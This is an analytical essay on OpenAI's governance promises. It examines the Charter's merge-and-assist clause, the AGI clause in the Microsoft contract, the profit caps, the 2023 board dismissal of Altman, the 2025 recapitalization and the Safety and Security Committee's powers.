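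The expert panel's 20 percent comes from multiplying its 80 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2100 by its one in four chance that, if so, it arrives by 2039. Altman's forecast comes from an interview that Not For Private Gain cites. The figures are rough because they assume the same chance every year, and few forecasters think that is right. Someone who expects progress to build gradually would give a lower chance for the next two years than the table does.

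Even so, the gap between the three forecasts for 2026 is too wide for the method to explain. The odds are far below the trigger by the panel's standard and right at it by Legg's. The Charter's definition does not settle which standard applies. It requires only "most" economically valuable work, which brings the date forward, but it does not exclude physical work, which could push the date back by years. OpenAI can defend either reading, and would have an interest in the one that let it keep competing.

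OpenAI's interest also affects who should make the estimate. Altman's forecast is about OpenAI's own system. If he is right, OpenAI is the project close to AGI, and it would not have to help anyone unless a rival were about to finish even sooner. A chief executive who needs investors and staff to believe the company is winning is badly placed to announce that a rival will get there first.

Most of these forecasts are also about AGI arriving anywhere, whereas the trigger is about one project. Suppose three companies have equal and independent chances of building AGI within two years. If each has a 50 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. If the chance that at least one succeeds is only 50 percent, each company's own chance is about 21 percent. In reality, the companies use similar methods and hire from the same pool of people, so their chances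 are correlated, and each company's chance would be between 21 and 50 percent. A forecaster can therefore think AGI is more likely than not within two years and still deny that any single company has met the condition.

### The case that OpenAI should already have stopped

In March 2026 an essay argued that OpenAI had met its own condition for no longer competing and should therefore stop. According to daily.dev's summary, *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, the essay cited Altman's predictions, which had shifted earlier to put AGI roughly two years away, and public rankings that placed OpenAI's main GPT models behind those of Anthropic and Google. The essay used the case to illustrate the gap between idealistic founding principles and economic incentives.

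Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz made a similar claim the following month in a New Yorker investigation of Altman, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported on April 6. In a passage that thezvi quotes, they cite a June 2025 blog post in which Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". They suggest that, under the Charter, this was arguably the moment when OpenAI might stop competing and start working with other companies.

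Both versions rely on what Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said, so OpenAI cannot easily dismiss the forecast as alarmism from outsiders. But to meet the condition, Anthropic or Google would need a better-than-even chance of building AGI itself, and a forecast that AGI will arrive in two years does not show which company will build it. Rankings of released models are weak evidence of that, because the order can change with the next release and the rankings leave out unreleased models.

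The rankings also put two companies ahead of OpenAI, while the clause describes helping one. A race between two competitors ends when one drops out, but with three or more, OpenAI could join Anthropic and leave Google racing against a stronger opponent, which might make both sides hurry. Standing aside could still help by extending the leader's lead, but it would no longer guarantee the time for precautions that the Charter was meant to secure.

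OpenAI could add that it does not consider the leading rival value-aligned, or that the two-year condition was only an example. These answers fit the promise's wording, so the essay does not show that OpenAI has broken it. The essay does show how little the promise requires. If Altman's public forecasts and a visible lead by two rivals don't oblige OpenAI even to publish its own estimate of those rivals' chances, outsiders have no practical way to tell when the condition has been met.

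### The principles of April 2026

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published a new statement of principles in which the promise does not appear. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under resilience he writes that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts". Together they would make sure that OpenAI had "sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further" with its work. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

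This passage is broader than the clause in some ways. It could apply while OpenAI is in the lead, whereas the 2018 promise applies only if a rival is ahead. It also covers governments and social problems, and "before proceeding" implies that OpenAI might pause. But Altman writes that OpenAI *expects* such periods, while the Charter says "we commit". He gives no probability or length of time that would mark the start of one, and does not say who would decide that the problems had been solved. Once they were solved, OpenAI would continue its own work, whereas under the Charter it would help another company succeed.

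The two documents are also based on different assumptions about how AGI will arrive. The clause makes sense if AGI is a single threshold that one project crosses first. Altman now describes a series of steps, in which society has to contend with "each successive level of AI capability", and he wants as many people as possible to have general AI. Without a single threshold, it is hard to say when a rival is close to AGI. And if a "small handful of companies" should not hold power over AI, putting OpenAI's resources behind its strongest competitor looks like a mistake. In a blog post earlier that month, which Desmarais quotes, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the only solution was for nobody to have the ring.

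This argument has some merit. A company that took over OpenAI's staff and computers just as it reached AGI would have enormous power, and the 2018 clause offers no protection against misuse of that power beyond the words "value-aligned". But the argument also suits a company that wants to keep competing, and wide access to AI does not by itself give developers more time for safety work.

### Whether the promise is still in force

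Desmarais described OpenAI's April principles as an update of its 2018 Charter and said that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". The principles omit the promise, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026 with the clause intact, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September.

OpenAI made the confusion likely. Altman's text does not mention the Charter, even though the Charter also claims to describe the principles OpenAI uses to carry out its mission. In its public policy agenda of June 3, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. Altman had promised in April to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change. Five months later, Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it regarded the older commitment.

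OpenAI also has a legal reason to keep the Charter in place. When it reorganized as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the corporation to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's condition, according to Delaware News (2025), is that the corporation will use those principles. Delaware's wording is more demanding, because a company could publish a document without following it.

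People who follow the agreements closely disagree about how much they achieve. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which quotes the remark, argues that by adopting the Charter again OpenAI had recommitted itself to stop competing and help a rival. But it also says the promise would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state, and it is not.

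The text of the California agreement gives both OpenAI and the state grounds to argue over whether the company may change its Charter. OpenAI signed the agreement, a San Francisco court can hear disputes about it, and neither party can end it alone. However, the agreement lists six kinds of corporate change that need the nonprofit's written approval and four that require 21 days' notice to the attorney general, and editing the Charter is on neither list. The agreement also identifies the Charter by its web address, whereas it refers to OpenAI's mission "as currently codified". OpenAI could therefore argue that it may change the page as long as it publishes the current version, while the state could reply that it agreed to the text of October 2025. A rival hoping for assistance is not a party to the agreement and would have trouble claiming anything under it.

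The clause might still matter indirectly. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If leaving a dangerous race counts as a safety issue, the directors could not refuse to leave merely because it would destroy the value of the shares. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how broadly it reads "safety and security".

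The Charter had more legal force before the reorganization. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit company, which placed the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI's first restructuring proposal, in December 2024, did not mention the Charter, and Not For Private Gain judged that the promise would have lapsed by default. The attorneys general preserved it in a weaker form, and OpenAI has neither acted on it nor abandoned it. If OpenAI removed the clause now, it would probably face a dispute with two states, but a court order to stop competing is much harder to imagine.

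### Steps toward using it

The best-documented episode concerns OpenAI's first contract with Microsoft, in 2019. According to the New Yorker, which thezvi quotes, Dario Amodei, then a senior figure at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the deal. Preserving the merge-and-assist clause was at the top, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually had a colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman told the magazine that he did not remember this.

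Amodei left the following year and co-founded Anthropic, so he has a competitor's reasons to think badly of OpenAI, and thezvi is openly hostile to Altman. The colleague's part in the story makes the provision's existence more credible than any one person's memory of the argument. The veto would not have cancelled the Charter's promise, since OpenAI could have stopped competing and lent a rival its researchers without merging. But it gave Microsoft, which was about to invest in OpenAI, control over a merger, the most complete form of assistance. This happened just over a year after OpenAI made the promise, when hardly anyone expected AGI soon. The quarrel still matters because Anthropic is now one of the companies that OpenAI might have to help, and Amodei and Altman would have to trust each other enough to agree on terms.

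OpenAI has not published a plan for carrying out the clause. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked it to disclose any information about how it would do so. The campaign repeated the request in September 2026, urging OpenAI to use its first annual report on the mission to confirm that it was still committed to the clause and describe any preparations. A useful plan could be fairly short. It would name the people who estimate rivals' progress, the definition of AGI they use, and what OpenAI would offer first.

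Altman has shown more interest in agreements that cover several companies. In September he told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks, and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Under such an agreement, OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals and would not have to decide which of them deserved its help.

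## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

The Charter's promise covered the case where someone else builds AGI first. If OpenAI built AGI first, it was relying on the AGI clause in its contract with Microsoft to keep investors from getting the technology. From 2019, Microsoft could use and sell what OpenAI developed, but only until OpenAI reached AGI. The companies weakened the clause in 2023 and 2025 and dropped it in April 2026.

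### A license that stopped at AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud computing provider through Azure. In announcing the deal, OpenAI (2019) explained that its research needed a lot of capital for computing power. It chose to cover the cost by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, because building a product, the obvious alternative, would have changed the organization's focus.

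OpenAI later stated on its website that the nonprofit's board "determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licenses to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) exclude such a system. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the passage. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025) quotes this testimony along with a reason Altman gave in 2020. He said that a company that built AGI could perhaps "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that anyone could ever reach, and that no single group of investors should have that.

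The board would have had wide discretion over what to do next. The technology writer M.G. Siegler points out that it could have published the technology for anyone to use or shut it off. The open letter adds that the nonprofit could have subsidized access or handed control to a government body.

The 2019 contract used the Charter's definition of AGI nearly word for word. The public learned this only in 2026, when the 36-page contract became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). When OpenAI announced the deal, it described AGI differently, as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. A system could meet that description but be unable to do most paid work, for example because it has no body.

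A finding of AGI would have given OpenAI sole control of its most valuable invention and ended Microsoft's access to it. Yet Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. Court records that GeekWire examined suggest why. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Microsoft could also get most of what it wanted without AGI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wanted the deal because he feared that Google was ahead in training models, and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected Microsoft to earn money mainly from sales of Azure computing.

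If OpenAI never reached AGI, Microsoft's access would run through 2030. Assuming a constant yearly probability, the 2016 survey implies about a 12 percent chance of AGI between 2019 and 2030. An executive who accepted that survey could treat the clause as a modest risk in an otherwise attractive license.

### The $100 billion test

Microsoft soon had much more to lose. It invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). In April 2022 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, referring to the early personal computer business, in which IBM had been Microsoft's larger partner. Nadella later testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*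 (2026) reported that planning documents from early 2023 set a target of a $92 billion return. Both that return and Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI depended on how OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, interpreted the AGI clause.

The companies added a financial condition in 2023 but did not disclose it. The Information reported it in December 2024 from documents OpenAI had given investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage saying that OpenAI would reach AGI only once it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition, so a system would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

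The profit condition makes more sense as a settlement with investors than as a definition of AGI. A general system might earn little if competitors sold similar ones cheaply, or if OpenAI gave it away. But OpenAI capped what investors could earn, so once its systems could make enough to pay them all up to the cap, Microsoft could lose its license and still get its money. The columnist Matt Levine had imagined something similar in 2023, in a passage that Willison quotes. In his story, OpenAI's nonprofit board writes investors a check for their capped return, dismisses them and goes back to running the company for humanity.

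The new condition made it much harder to declare AGI early. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. The word "ability" left some room for argument, since a system might be able to earn $100 billion long before it did so, but someone would have had to forecast its profits. Anyone who read only the Charter's definition would have thought the nonprofit could declare AGI as soon as OpenAI built it.

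OpenAI's board would still decide when Microsoft lost its rights, but Microsoft had some say in who joined the board. In November 2023, after the board had fired Altman and while his return was still uncertain, he and other insiders asked Nadella about possible new directors. Nadella objected to two of them, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he objected because the two candidates had ties to competitors, and that the board could have ignored him.

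### A panel of experts

By 2025, the two companies had opposing interests in the clause. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* describes OpenAI's incentive to announce AGI as early as possible, to regain control of its technology, and Microsoft's incentive to delay it. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the contract also stopped Microsoft from developing AGI itself. If that ban outlasted a declaration, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's AGI and be unable to build its own.

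OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to become a public benefit corporation, because the 2019 investment had given Microsoft the right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure. It had also given Microsoft the right to approve mergers, which Amodei had objected to. The Decoder reported that Microsoft withheld its consent because it wanted the AGI clause removed. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion in financing if it did not convert by the end of the year.

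The companies signed a new agreement on October 28, 2025. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI, subject to unspecified "safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

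This largely reversed the purpose of the 2019 clause. The research rights covered OpenAI's methods and models meant only for internal use, so Microsoft would have lost access to those methods and to any AGI that OpenAI kept in-house. But if OpenAI turned the AGI into a product, Microsoft could use it until the end of 2032.

OpenAI would still have gained from a positive verdict. It was to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the rate as 20 percent. OpenAI took in more than $20 billion in 2025, so if the share applied to all of it, Microsoft was due about $4 billion for that year. A positive verdict would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's IP and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API. But Microsoft no longer stood to lose the models themselves, and Fortune (2025) called the panel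 a win for Microsoft.

The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a premature declaration but could do nothing if OpenAI never made one. The announcement did not specify who would choose the panel's members, what evidence they would examine, or whether the $100 billion condition still applied. The same restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, which left no maximum profit for the condition to refer to.

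The experts would have had much to dispute in the definition alone. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone can measure how well a system performs economically valuable work before companies put it to use, and what happens if legal or ethical concerns delay that use. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant when the time came.

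### Fixed dates instead of a test

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that the terms of their own partnership had not changed. They wrote that the contract's definition of AGI "remains the same", as does the process for deciding whether OpenAI has achieved it (OpenAI, 2026). The companies replaced the agreement two months later.

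The immediate cause was a dispute about cloud computing. Microsoft had hinted it might contest the Amazon deal, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Altman and Nadella then negotiated to avoid what The Information's *OpenAI-Microsoft's Averted Legal Battle, Google’s Pentagon Deal, Musk v Altman Opening Statements* (2026) calls a legal war.

The new terms, published by OpenAI (2026) on April 27, depend on dates and a sum of money:

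| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI declares it, and a panel verifies | No one named |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Until AGI, otherwise through 2030 | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive license | Until AGI | Until AGI | No |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until AGI, otherwise through 2030 | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
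| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until AGI | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

The announcement does not mention AGI. It says that OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded from these words that the clause was dead. *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) reported that the panel was also gone and that OpenAI might never have to announce AGI. The full contract is not public, and it is unclear what happened to the research rights. But nothing in the published terms changes if OpenAI reaches AGI, so the companies have abandoned the clause as a limit on Microsoft's commercial rights.

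Both companies explained the change by saying that "the rapid pace of innovation" required their partnership to evolve. They wanted flexibility and certainty, and said that greater predictability would help them build AI platforms at scale. This explanation is plausible, if incomplete. A company cannot easily plan data centers around a license that might end on a disputed date, and planning gets harder as that date seems to get closer.

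Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in return no longer had to fear a finding of AGI. It also stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. It could no longer end its payments to Microsoft early by declaring AGI, but those payments were now capped. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) says the cap could help OpenAI's pitch to investors as it prepares to go public.

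At 20 percent, OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue subject to sharing. If its technology becomes enormously profitable before 2030, OpenAI keeps everything above that amount without having to persuade anyone that the technology is AGI. The cap therefore gives OpenAI part of what the clause had promised it, with less to litigate. Musk's lawsuit had used the clause against the two companies, and Siegler observed that a jury might have to decide what AGI was when nobody had a concrete definition.

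### What the public lost

Critics had already objected to this outcome in April 2025. *Not for Private Gain* argued that under the existing structure, the nonprofit would control AGI and have a legal duty to use it for humanity's benefit. Under OpenAI's restructuring plan, it argued, AGI would presumably belong to the company and its investors. OpenAI later changed the plan so that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the corporation's directors. But the foundation cannot end Microsoft's license on the ground that a model is AGI. OpenAI's *Our structure* page once described the board's power to decide whether a model is AGI, but the current version does not mention it.

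The public also lost out because OpenAI no longer had a financial reason to say when it had reached AGI. While money depended on the answer, OpenAI had an incentive to make the claim, Microsoft had an incentive to test it, and from October 2025 a panel would have examined it. That process might have been slow and bitter, but few other arrangements would have led two well-informed companies to argue over the evidence.

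The 2019 clause could protect the public only if OpenAI's board was willing to cut off its largest investor. By 2023, the board would reportedly have had to wait until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay the investors in full. The board never used the power, so its practical value is unknown.

A fixed date, such as the end of 2032, is much easier to apply because no expert panel has to confirm it. But who benefits from fixed dates depends on when AGI arrives. Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI, the forecast of the experts surveyed in spring 2026 implies about a 10 percent chance that it arrives while Microsoft's license lasts. Legg's forecast, for a less demanding kind of AGI, implies nearly 90 percent. The license will probably expire before AGI exists if the experts are right, but if Legg is right, Microsoft will probably have the right to sell AGI, which OpenAI once said no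 investor should own.

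## OpenAI's profit cap and nonprofit control

The AGI clause concerned who could use the technology. OpenAI relied on its corporate structure to control who would get the money the technology earned. In March 2019, four months before the Microsoft deal, it created a for-profit company that could raise capital and placed it under the control of the existing nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, the profit cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

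OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. They included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and a charitable foundation belonging to Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, according to Fortune (2019). OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and declined to disclose Microsoft's. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now". The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* interprets this as the cap for new investors. Microsoft's early-2023 target of a $92 billion return on $13 billion is about seven times its investment, which would fit under a single-digit cap.

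The nonprofit's directors had full control of the company, and their duty was to the mission, not to the investors. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the company at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

Neither rule depended on when AGI arrived. The cap would matter whenever profits became enormous, and the board could use its control at any time. Early doubts were about whether OpenAI would keep the rules once they became expensive. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked how anyone could know that the 100x cap would not later become 1,000x. He also asked whether directors with a financial stake might use their wealth to take over the board's decisions.

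### A cap that would grow by 20 percent a year

In 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. The forum post, which cites both, adds that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. The report is credible, but it is unconfirmed because the contracts with investors are private.

A rise of 20 percent a year normally compounds. If the cap stood at 100 times in 2025, it would be 100 × 1.2ⁿ after *n* years. If each increase were instead 20 percent of the original cap, it would be 100 + 20*n*. The choice makes little difference at first and an enormous one later:

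| Year | Cap with compounding | Cap without compounding | Most that $10 million could earn, with compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 times | 100 times | $1 billion |
| 2028 | 173 times | 160 times | $1.7 billion |
| 2035 | 619 times | 300 times | $6.2 billion |
| 2045 | 3,834 times | 500 times | $38 billion |
| 2061 | About 70,900 times | 820 times | $709 billion |

With compounding, the cap would pass Irpan's figure of 1,000 in 2038. A fixed cap limits the total an investor can ever receive, whereas a cap that compounds at 20 percent a year limits only how fast that total can grow. Very few investments grow that fast for decades, so in the long run the cap would hardly restrain anyone.

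The cap is unusual among the companies' rules because slow progress would have weakened it more than fast progress. If AGI arrived in 2061, the even-chance date from the 2016 survey, the cap would have grown about 700-fold. If AGI arrived in 2028, as Legg expects, a first-round investor's cap would be less than twice the original. A company that wanted to protect the public's share therefore had little to lose from the increase if it expected AGI soon, but was giving most of that share away if it expected AGI in forty years.

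### The board dismisses Altman

The board used its control on Friday, November 17, 2023. Four of its six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them, and removed Brockman as chair. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats. The four did not have to wait for a trigger or prove that Altman had broken a rule.

Five days later Altman was returning as chief executive. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Many of them also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Some investors considered suing the board, according to a Reuters report cited by Not For Private Gain. The directors gave the public almost no explanation, so staff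 who might have supported them had little basis for doing so.

The board clearly had legal control of OpenAI, but it could still lose everything the company needed to operate. OpenAI's staff could credibly threaten to leave, as DeepMind's founders could not, because Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology and owned the data centers it ran on. If they had moved, the nonprofit would have had full control of a company with hardly any employees.

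The episode also showed that people inside OpenAI disagreed about the directors' duties. Shortly after the dismissal, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, reportedly told Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted for it, that her vote had violated her duties. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, which recounts the exchange, argues that under the nonprofit structure her duty was to humanity, not to shareholders. A director with that duty could accept damage to the company that an ordinary director could not. But if the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would have continued the same work under an owner with no such duty, so holding out might not have served humanity.

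Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left the board, Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor became chair. A law firm then reviewed the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI said the firm had traced it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review. If the summary is right, faster progress toward AGI did not cause the board's decision. The board had the formal power to make that decision, but faster progress may have contributed to its reversal, since ChatGPT's success had made the company far more valuable to its staff and to Microsoft.

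### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the two organizations. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation but, as Not For Private Gain interprets the proposal, would have no more say than any other minority shareholder.

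Former employees, academics and charities objected, and Musk had already sued. The most important legal objection was that OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity, which cannot simply give up valuable rights to its investors. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to oppose the change. This gave both states leverage that the board had lacked in 2023, because staff could not escape a court order by changing employers.

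On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control but the profit caps would go. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when it looked as if a single AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. His argument is about competition rather than timelines, and it is partly sound. An investor choosing between two similar companies will prefer the one that doesn't limit returns, so a cap makes it harder to raise money. But competition also makes it less likely that any one company will earn a hundred times its investors' money, and if none does, the cap costs investors nothing. OpenAI therefore needed to remove the cap only if investors still thought a windfall was possible, and the cap was written for that case.

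Investors also had bargaining power. Obsolete expected OpenAI to avoid repaying them $26.6 billion because they would accept continued nonprofit control in exchange for the removal of the profit caps. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, sees the same pressure across the industry. Training and running AI systems costs so much that companies must keep raising money, and she argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all resolve conflicts in favor of financial interests, despite their different legal forms.

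OpenAI completed the change, which it called a recapitalization, on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The comparison below follows Not For Private Gain's analysis of the three versions:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | None beyond its shares | Appoints the corporation's directors and can block actions on safety and security grounds |
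| Mission or profit | Mission comes first | Directors weigh both | Mission alone on safety and security; otherwise directors weigh both |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps not mentioned | No caps |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2 percent, plus everything above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

OpenAI abandoned the profit cap and greatly narrowed the nonprofit's control. It had planned to remove that control, but the attorneys general got it to agree to keep some.

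### What the foundation received for the caps

Whether the foundation made a good trade depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors and employees could have received at most *K* in total under their caps, and OpenAI eventually pays out total profits of *V*. Leaving aside its old 2 percent stake, the foundation would have received *V* − *K* under the caps, or nothing if profits never reached *K*. With 26 percent of the shares, it receives 0.26*V*. The caps would have given it more only if *V* is above about 1.35 times *K*.

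If *K* is $1 trillion and profits come to $1.2 trillion, the foundation gets $312 billion from its shares, compared with $200 billion under the caps. If profits come to $10 trillion, it gets $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. The new arrangement is better for the public if OpenAI is an ordinary success and much worse if it captures a large part of the world economy. Outsiders cannot work out *K* because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps. If the caps were rising by 20 percent a year, *K* was rising too.

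The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to additional shares, which narrows the gap in the most profitable futures. It takes effect if the corporation's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers. At the end of 2025 the foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing described in a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those rights are presumably the warrant.

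Not For Private Gain warns that the tenfold target gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public would benefit from caution, and that this could bias decisions about releasing models. The concern is reasonable, although delaying one release by a month would rarely decide whether the shares rise tenfold by 2040. The ordinary shares probably create a stronger incentive, because the foundation gains from every increase in their price. The old structure had this problem too, since the nonprofit would have received its largest payments only if OpenAI earned more than its investors were allowed to keep.

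One advantage of shares is that the foundation can start spending before OpenAI earns a windfall. The foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to the tax filing, and announced in March 2026 that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain points out that $1 billion is under 1 percent of the foundation's assets, while the law requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent. The paper describes the pace as odd for an organization whose leaders expect AGI so soon.

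### The powers in the California agreement

The foundation's remaining control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and from the agreements with the two attorneys general. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety.

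Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, only the foundation can appoint the corporation's directors, but both the foundation and the corporation's shareholders can remove them. Not For Private Gain reports that shareholders need a two-thirds vote to remove a director and cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes its 26 percent against, about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support the removal. If new share sales reduced the foundation's stake to 20 percent, that figure would fall to about 83 percent. Shareholders could not choose the replacement, so their removal power is mostly useful for threatening a director they consider too cautious.

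The agreement requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. It gives its strongest powers to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the foundation's board. A contract between the foundation and the corporation must give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the corporation's safety and security actions. The SSC can require safeguards and can halt a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

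That last power is well suited to uncertain forecasts. A capability threshold works only if its authors anticipated the danger and set the level correctly. The SSC can stop a model because of a danger that nobody had written down. Hassabis's objection to safety charters doesn't apply to a committee with this much discretion, because it needs no firm lines drawn in advance. The committee does need to know what is happening inside the company and be willing to act on it, and the agreement tries to provide for both:

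- The SSC's chair must not sit on the corporation's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
- The corporation must give the foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two cannot agree on what those are, the foundation's board decides.
- At least one more foundation director had to be someone outside the corporation's board within a year.
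- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The corporation's chief compliance officer provides it, together with outside lawyers.

The agreement also allows these powers to shrink. The foundation keeps control of the corporation only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board can give them up. It must tell the attorney general in advance of any material change to the SSC's authority, but the agreement does not say he must approve the change. A September 2024 board resolution and the contract with the corporation set out the SSC's full powers, but OpenAI has published neither.

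### What the Musk trial revealed

Much of the public evidence about how the SSC works came out because Musk sued OpenAI. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the nonprofit mission. He asked the court to remove both men from their roles and to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict left the recapitalization in place, but it does not settle whether OpenAI is keeping its agreements with the attorneys general, because Musk had not sued over them.

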